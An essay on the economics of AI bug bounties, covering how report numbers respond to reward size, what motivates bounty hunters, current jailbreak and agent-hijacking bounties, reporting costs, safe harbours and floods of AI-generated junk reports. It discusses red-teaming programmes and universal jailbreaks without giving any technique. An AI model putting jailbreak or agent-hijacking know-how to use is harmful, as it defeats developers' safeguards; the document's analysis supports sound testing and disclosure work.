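*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) gives what it describes as the first academic estimate of how strongly the number of valid reports responds to bounty size. It uses records from August 2014 to January 2020 from HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes for other organisations, covering more than 50,000 valid reports. For the median programme, it estimates an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, meaning that a 10% larger bounty brings about 1% to 2% more valid reports. It concludes that hackers' motives are largely non-monetary. Ng worked at HackerOne, which benefits if companies believe that small bounties are enough.

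The estimate comes from a regression of the number of valid reports per month on the bounty and on programme characteristics such as age and the company's revenue. In the main results, doubling the bounty is associated with about half an extra report a month, an increase of 12% to 14% for the median programme, which received four a month.

This method is weaker than Google's before-and-after comparison in one important respect. Sridhar and Ng corrected for reverse causation involving the speed at which companies fix bugs and the arrival of new programmes, but not for reverse causation involving the bounty itself. If companies raise bounties when they receive fewer reports, high bounties will coincide with few reports, and the effect of money will look smaller than it is. They also had no measure of how severe the bugs were, and think their estimate is probably too low for this reason.

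The HackerOne range of 0.1 to 0.2 is comparable with the Google study's figure for all bugs, 0.21, whose interval covers most of that range. The Google figure for Tier 0 bugs is much higher, at 7.24, but an average over all bugs can hide a strong response by a few. Tier 0 bugs made up about 1% of the total before Google raised its rewards, yet they account for nearly a quarter of the increase in bugs. HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that newcomers care least about the price and the best hackers care most, which also fits Google's results.

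So the studies don't conflict, though their close agreement may be partly luck. The median bounty in the HackerOne data was $367, while Google paid $1,507 on average before the rise. Neither study shows what would happen if all companies raised their rewards together. To Wang and colleagues' knowledge, no major competing programme changed its prices in the second half of 2024, so Google could attract people from elsewhere. If every AI developer doubled its bounties, some of these gains would disappear, and one company might find more flaws only because another found fewer.

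### What bounty hunters want

Money is the most important motive for people who already hunt bounties, but learning comes close behind. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting factors, and interviewed 24. They turned the ratings into scores, where the ratio of two factors' scores gives the odds that a hunter ranks the first above the second. Money scored 0.191, learning 0.170, enjoyment 0.140 and altruism 0.062, and reputation came near the bottom. A hunter therefore has a 53% chance of ranking money above learning, but is three times as likely to rank money above altruism as below it.

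The learning these hunters value is mostly about hacking techniques, not about getting better results from a product. It can still lead to unpaid exploration, since a hunter who tries a new method on a familiar target learns something even if the attack fails. Eighteen of the 24 interviewees mentioned learning from other people's published reports. If an AI bounty requires hunters to sign a non-disclosure agreement, they can't publish their discoveries or use them to teach others, so the developer may have to pay them more to make up for that.

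The interviews also suggest that hunters pay attention to different parts of a price list. Three who specialized in severe bugs cared more about large rewards for those than about other payments. Three others looked mainly at payments for minor and medium bugs, because they doubted they would find anything more serious. Raising only the top reward would do little to attract them. One hunter looked for programmes that paid nothing, since bugs were easier to find there, and another reported bugs regardless of payment.

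Hunters also rated legal protection highly, just behind enjoyment. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 leading HackerOne researchers in which nearly a quarter had not reported a vulnerability because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared being sued. A promise not to sue costs much less than a higher bounty and may bring in findings that people already have.

All of this evidence comes from people who chose to take part in paid programmes, and most of those who answered the ratings survey had already published a bug report. It is weak evidence of what would make an ordinary user report a chatbot's mistake. Stated motives also differ from behaviour. A hunter who ranks money first may still report every bug found by accident, whatever the reward.

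### Does pay weaken unpaid motivation?

A bounty could also reduce unpaid testing if payment made an enjoyable activity feel like work. Psychologists often test for this by paying some people to do an interesting task, then stopping the payments and watching whether they continue in their free time. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) combined 128 studies and found that expected rewards made people less likely to continue. The effect was 0.40 standard deviations for rewards given for taking part and 0.28 for rewards given for doing well.

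By these estimates, both bounties and the free-pull model's bonuses would weaken unpaid motivation, and the bonuses would weaken it somewhat more because they reward the attempt. But the experiments measure what people do after the money stops, so a developer that pays continuously may still get more testing in total. The risk of losing unpaid testing is greater for a developer that closes its bounty after a few months.

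Evidence on how people perform while they are being paid is more mixed. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a meta-analysis covering 40 years of research, found that incentives better predicted how much people produced, while intrinsic motivation better predicted quality. Irsova's meta-analysis of economics experiments found that financial incentives had only a weak effect on performance, even in the laboratory, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Both meta-analyses average over many kinds of tasks, and probably few of those tasks resembled spending a week trying to break a well-guarded model.

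The closest evidence from skilled volunteers concerns open-source software. Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, studied a scheme that lets the public sponsor developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Developers who opted in produced more, although opting in alone brought no money. Those who then received money started fewer new projects, however small the amount, and did less for the community, but put no less effort into coding. The overall effect on innovation still seemed positive. Maas, in *Open-Source Software Creators*, reports the researchers' guess that being paid makes a task seem harder and less enjoyable.

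If AI testers reacted the same way, paid ones would keep working but might try fewer new ideas of their own. That would matter because the late 2025 competition depended heavily on a few inventive people. Google's data show no sign of such a decline, since bugs without a tier increased along with the rest. But everyone in that study had already joined a paying programme, so it can't show what happens when a company starts paying people who used to test for fun.

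Money can also lower the quality of reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool, ended their bounty in January 2026 because it gave people too strong an incentive to invent problems, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

### What AI developers pay for now

OpenAI's two programmes for model behaviour differ greatly in reward and scope. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five biosafety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward and made the programme permanent, and it now covers GPT-5.6. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. Partial successes may earn smaller awards.

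OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty covers hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions or controls on automation. It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and the company can take a specific step to fix them. The maximum reward is $7,500, for severe problems that testers can reproduce consistently, according to SecurityWeek.

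*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum before the July increase, describes the terms at Anthropic and Google as well. Anthropic's reward for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and later to $35,000. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, also listed Anthropic's reward as $25,000 in its July 2025 comparison of seven developers. At that time, DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounty for model behaviour, and Meta's covered only privacy and security problems such as extracting training data. Wang and colleagues also list Microsoft as having a new bounty programme for AI.

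| Programme | What it pays for | Who can take part | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biosafety questions | Accepted applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | The public | $7,500 |
| Anthropic | New jailbreaks that yield detailed answers to set biological questions | Accepted or invited researchers, under a non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 |
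| Google | Harmful actions by AI systems, leaks of users' data, theft of models; no jailbreaks | Outside researchers | $20,000 |

According to the essay, OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. At $50 an hour, that pays for five hours, which is enough for someone who stumbled on a problem to report it but not for the 40 hours of searching in the earlier example. The large biology rewards are aimed at professionals. At the same hourly rate, someone who thinks they have a one in ten chance of winning $50,000 could reasonably spend 100 hours trying, twice as long as under the old reward.

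The essay favours the explanation that OpenAI has made few awards because its systems are already robust. It also says that too few people may know about the programme, or that the company may define valid reports narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects. The essay recommends public examples of both, easier entry to the private programmes, and studies by developers of whether their own bounties help.

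It also objects to the rule that an attack on a user's agent must work at least half the time. An attack that works once in a hundred tries would fail this test, yet someone who sent it to 10,000 users could expect to hijack about 100 of their agents. The rule makes reports easier to check, but it gives testers in this bounty little reason to look for rare failures.

### What an estimate for AI would take

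No AI bounty programme seems to have published the data needed to estimate how the number of findings changes with the size of the reward. Such an estimate would require at least the number of distinct valid findings per month before and after a change in reward. OpenAI's safety programme has made six awards in total, but that figure can't be compared with one at a different reward level. SecurityWeek puts Google's bounties for 2025 at $17 million, but that total doesn't separate AI from ordinary software.

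Even with full records from the biology programme, the effect of the reward would be hard to isolate, because OpenAI changed the reward, the model and the length of the programme at nearly the same time. A challenge to find one universal jailbreak also produces few successes to count. The hours testers spend and the time until the first success would be more informative, provided OpenAI included testers who failed.

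The rising prices also don't show whether larger rewards bring extra findings. Developers may pay more because they value a jailbreak more highly, because finding one takes longer, or because competitors have raised their rewards. The first reason could hold even if larger rewards brought none.

OpenAI's software bounty offers a better opportunity to test the effect of larger rewards. OpenAI had already raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 (*Security on the path to AGI*). In November 2026 it changed rewards much more widely, and Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A study could follow Google's example and compare findings before and after the change, although new bonuses and rapidly improving AI tools would make the effect of larger rewards harder to isolate.

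The company is also applying the new rates to reports that were still waiting for a decision, and topping up bounties from the previous 30 days. The higher rates can't have prompted those findings, because researchers had already submitted them. An analysis would therefore have to date each finding by when the researcher submitted it. Even then, it would measure how rewards affect reports of software flaws, and reports of jailbreaks could respond differently.

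## How do developers learn what users have found?

An AI developer can see many of its users' pulls but often can't tell what the answers were worth to those users, whereas the principal in Shi and colleagues' model sees every pull and every reward.

### What a developer can see

When people use a model through the developer's own website or app, the developer can record each request and answer, along with the model version and any tools the model used. The developer can then search these records automatically for signs of failure.

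Records can also expose people who would be unlikely to report what they found, even for a bounty. *Anthropic Blocks Users After Claude Is Linked to Potential Bioweapons Research* (Eastman, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked users whose work with its Claude models pointed to possible bioweapons research. The company also described Iran-linked cases in which people used Claude for influence campaigns, surveillance and research on US naval activity. But Anthropic can count only the misuse it notices, and it no longer sees what people try next once it blocks them.

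Much use of deployed models leaves no record that the developer can read. Data-protection law, such as the EU's GDPR, limits what companies may do with personal data and how long they may keep it. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no conversations. With an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers, the developer sees only what somebody reports.

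These gaps are probably not random, because hospitals, banks and law firms have strong reasons to insist on confidentiality. A developer may therefore see the least of the work where mistakes matter most. Finding no problems in ordinary chats is weak evidence about how the model performs in that work.

US state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents, but they don't specify what evidence developers must keep (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*).

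### Answers that look fine

Suppose a user asks a model to add up an expense report and it gives the wrong total. The developer has a record of the request and the answer, but nobody can tell the total is wrong without adding up the figures again. The user may find out a week later, when the accounts department returns the form. Similarly, a programmer may copy code out of a chat and see it crash where the developer can't. In the theory's terms, the developer sees the agent's pull but not the reward, like the principal in Liu and Ratliff's model.

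Automatic checks help, but reviewing the conversations they flag becomes expensive when failures are rare. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and a check catches 90% of failures but also flags 1% of the conversations without one. Out of a million conversations, it flags 90 real failures and about 10,000 false alarms. If a person needs three minutes to read each flagged conversation, reading them all takes about 500 hours. At $50 an hour, the developer pays about $25,000, or $280 per failure found, even though the users did the searching for free.

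### What it costs to report

A user who knows that an answer was wrong can tell the developer, but first has to find out where to send the report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. Instead of reporting jailbreaks to the developer, many people post them on social media, where attackers can read them too.

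OpenAI's bounty form has four required fields, while the one from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has 18 to 20. Finders want short forms, but developers need details such as the model version and whether the person used a website, an API or another company's product. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so a user who finds one has to contact each company. If the first report takes two hours and each additional form takes half an hour, telling five developers takes four hours, which raises the cost from $100 to $200.

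The researchers built FLARE-AI to make reporting easier. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which later questions appear. Only six fields are required, and the finder can send the finished report to many organisations at once. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes, but nobody has yet measured whether the system gets more people to report.

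### Failures that nobody wants to hear about

Many companies have no channel for users to report failures, or have one that excludes the failures ordinary users are most likely to meet. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these, 40% paid bounties, 16% had a policy for accepting reports but did not pay for them, and 36% had no public channel. Most of the rest gave only a contact address.

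Only 48 of the companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Eleven mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports of them. Seven mentioned hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and only one of those accepted reports of them. By contrast, nine of the ten policies that mentioned theft of a model accepted reports of it. Companies usually excluded a behaviour because it was expected, it did no demonstrable harm, or testers couldn't reproduce it reliably.

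These rules are reasonable for a security team, which has to fix specific flaws. But Piao and colleagues also found that most public AI incidents involve harmful or false content, which these policies often exclude. Some companies accept such reports through a separate, unpaid channel. A user who finds the security page first may read that the problem is "out of scope" and give up.

### The risk of losing an account

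Users who report a jailbreak may be admitting that they broke the terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that these terms, and the way companies enforce them, discourage honest testing because researchers fear suspension or legal action. According to Stanford HAI, a university research institute, companies' terms around that time forbade people to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection.

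A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. In the survey by Piao and colleagues, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had such a clause, compared with 18% of the others. Only about one in five of all the companies, including those with no policy, offered this protection. HackerOne (2026) later published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that organisations can adopt, although each programme still decides which systems it covers.

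Legal protection doesn't stop a company from closing a tester's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) therefore proposes a second, technical safe harbour, in which companies would guarantee continued access to researchers who follow their guidelines. Without that guarantee, honest testers may avoid the weaknesses that malicious users exploit. Telling the two groups apart is difficult and may require the company to review researchers in advance or hear appeals after a suspension.

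Even a small risk of losing an account can deter reporting more than a small bounty encourages it. Suppose a report takes $100 worth of time to write, and the finder would lose $2,000 worth of work and convenience if the company closed their account. A 5% chance of closure adds an expected $100 to the cost of reporting. The company could remove this cost by credibly promising not to close accounts over reports. Otherwise, it would have to double its payment to offset the risk. Some flaws carry a more serious risk. If an image model produces child sexual abuse material, even keeping the evidence may be a crime, and only one of the 12 reporting systems had guidance on this.

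Secrecy terms can also deter unpaid finders who want to publish, though nine of the 12 systems allow public disclosure. The non-disclosure agreements in the biosafety programmes make sense, because publication could help someone make a weapon. For a less dangerous failure, a developer could ask finders to keep it secret only until the problem is fixed.

### What happened when curl stopped paying

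There is little evidence on how well credit, access or a visible fix works as a reward. The organisers of the US public exercise, for example, didn't measure the effect of offering a chance of a place at a later event. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research in which bug hunters complained of slow replies, disputes over severity and limited feedback, so they probably value a prompt answer.

The best evidence comes from curl, the open-source tool whose maintainers announced the end of their bounty in January 2026 and closed it on 1 February. Lead developer Stenberg (2026) wrote on 12 February that reports had fallen at first, although some AI-generated junk kept coming. The maintainers had also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, but they soon decided this was a mistake and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (*curl security moves again*, 2026).

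By late April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), junk reports were no longer a problem, and 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Nearly all the reporters had used AI.

Good reports therefore continued without a bounty. This doesn't prove that the money had no effect, because AI tools were improving at the same time. Maintainers of many other open-source projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, which suggests that better tools caused much of the increase. The reporters' motives are also unclear. Because so many products use curl, finding a flaw in it may improve a researcher's reputation or advertise a company's AI tool, whereas reporting that a chatbot added up an expense report wrongly brings no such recognition.

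By October 2026, this success had so overloaded the maintainers that they began asking people to submit all but the most serious vulnerabilities to the project's public issue tracker, where others could help assess them.

### The cost of reading reports

AI tools can make it profitable to send reports that are nearly all wrong. Suppose a tool writes a plausible report for $1, and one report in 200 earns a $250 bounty. The sender makes an average profit of 25 cents per report. If assessing each report takes 15 minutes of staff time at $50 an hour, the company spends $2,500 on assessment for every $250 bounty it pays.

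Bugcrowd, a platform whose clients include OpenAI, received more than four times its usual number of submissions during three weeks in March 2026. Most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards flaws found in widely used software, paused new submissions for a similar reason, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Google changed its Android and Chrome programmes to favour short reports with proof of the bug.

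Google went further and, on 1 October 2026, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software, because the vast majority of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company has promised an update in early 2027. Meanwhile, Google is directing researchers to other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to the code.

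Other programmes have made it harder to take part. In May 2026, GitHub began requiring a working demonstration of each flaw, and by July it had split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Immunefi, a bounty platform, limits new researchers to one report a day until they earn a payment. Another platform, Cantina, takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam.

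### When entry rules backfire

Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, ask whether such rules benefit the company running the bounty. In their model, skilled researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. A researcher takes part only if the expected gain covers the cost that the rules impose, such as the time needed to build a demonstration. Stricter rules drive some researchers away but don't affect attackers, who never use the platform. The company's total cost is

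breach damage + bounties + β × total search effort by researchers,

where β is the cost of reading the reports that one unit of search effort produces. With fewer researchers, the company has less to read and pays fewer bounties, but attackers win more of the races.

In the main example, stricter rules reduce the number of skilled researchers from about 26 to 9, while the bounty stays the same. Before the rules change, costs without any reading come to 13.1 in the model's own units.

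| β | Reading as a share of total cost before the change | Effect of stricter rules on total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 12% | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 22% | −1.05 |
| 0.6 | 30% | −2.17 |
| 0.8 | 36% | −3.28 |

The company gains when β is above about 0.211. By a rough calculation from the published figures, reading reports makes up about 13% of the company's total cost at that threshold, before the rules change. β itself is not a price per report.

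The threshold depends heavily on the chosen numbers. It falls to 0.118 if a breach costs a third as much and rises to 0.849 if a breach costs about three times as much, so strict rules are riskier when failures are more dangerous. It also falls if attackers have less to gain. At the example's values, a company that keeps adjusting its bounty never benefits from stricter rules, because lowering the bounty is a cheaper way to discourage researchers.

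The model leaves out low-quality reports, which are the reason for these rules. Its savings come entirely from having fewer skilled researchers. A rule that mostly stopped low-quality reports would therefore do better than it does in the model. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that filters aimed at worthless reports are better than general barriers, provided they reject few good ones.

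The model also leaves out the people most relevant to free exploration. A user who comes across one failure at work has no record of earlier reports and little reason to risk a deposit. Rules that are strictest for newcomers may exclude the users who searched without pay, while barely affecting professionals.

Companies can partly check whether a rule has helped. A rule has helped if it saves more on reading and bounties than the number of valid severe reports lost multiplied by the damage an attacker would do with one such flaw. If a rule saves $60,000 and the company loses three severe reports on flaws that could each do $15,000 of damage, the rule was worthwhile. If each flaw could do $1 million of damage, this test doesn't show that the rule was worthwhile.

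### Cheap searching, expensive checking

AI tools reduce the cost of searching for paid and unpaid testers alike. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, give the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, later credited a stronger Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, with finding 271 bugs that it fixed in a single release. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the scarce resource is now the work of checking and fixing what the tools find. They calculate the cost of a confirmed finding as

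(cost of generating candidates + cost of checking them) / (number of candidates × share that are real).

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 candidates at $2 each, checking each one takes an hour at $50, and 10% are real. Each confirmed finding then costs $520. Making the tool free would reduce that to $500, while halving the checking time would reduce it to $270.

If AI tools cut the 40-hour search in the earlier example to four hours, a $300 bounty would be enough instead of $2,100. Some bounties could therefore fall even if users' own learning contributed nothing. But attackers would save the same time, so developers would have less time to fix each flaw.

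Developers can run these tools themselves. When curl's maintainers assessed 45 findings from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic tool, they confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). The result was useful, but the maintainers still had to check all 45 findings. Software flaws are easier to confirm than many model failures, because a tester can often demonstrate a flaw by crashing the program. A tool that searches for bad advice about local tenancy law needs some way to check the advice against the law, whereas a tenant or a lawyer may notice the mistake immediately.

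*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten US state bills on advanced AI and finds that none includes a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research.

### Would a small payment for reporting be enough?

If users already run into a failure, a small payment for reporting it could achieve most of what a bounty does. In an earlier example, a failure that occurred once in ten million conversations reached about 120 users a week. If each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the developer has an 11% chance of hearing about it within a week. At 1% the chance is 70%, and at 5% it is over 99%. The developer could expect six reports a week at the 5% rate, so even if it paid $100 for each, it would spend $600 a week. Deliberate testers would need about 30 million tries for a 95% chance of seeing the same failure once. For common failures, the developer may not need to pay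 at all, since it would hear about them even if only a tiny share of users reported them.

Reading users' reports could cost a developer far more than the payments for them. If one in 100,000 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users sent a worthless report each week, it would receive 12,000. At six minutes each, reading them would cost $60,000 a week. A payment large enough to attract people with no real finding would increase the number of worthless reports.

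A developer can reduce both costs by letting users report failures from inside the conversation. Its records can supply the model version and the exact exchange, so the user only has to mark the answer and explain what was wrong. At $50 an hour, two minutes of the user's time costs less than $2. The developer can then rerun the request automatically to see how often the failure recurs, and have staff read only reports of failures it doesn't already know about. It would have to wait until after these checks to pay, and pay only for new failures, because people could otherwise provoke the same mistake repeatedly for money.

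This arrangement is inferred from the costs and from the Google study's account of incidental researchers, and nobody seems to have tested it on ordinary users of an AI model. A developer could test it by offering different small rewards to randomly chosen groups of users and counting the new, valid failures each group reported. The developer would also need to promise not to punish people for what they reported, or the users who break rules for fun might not report what they found.
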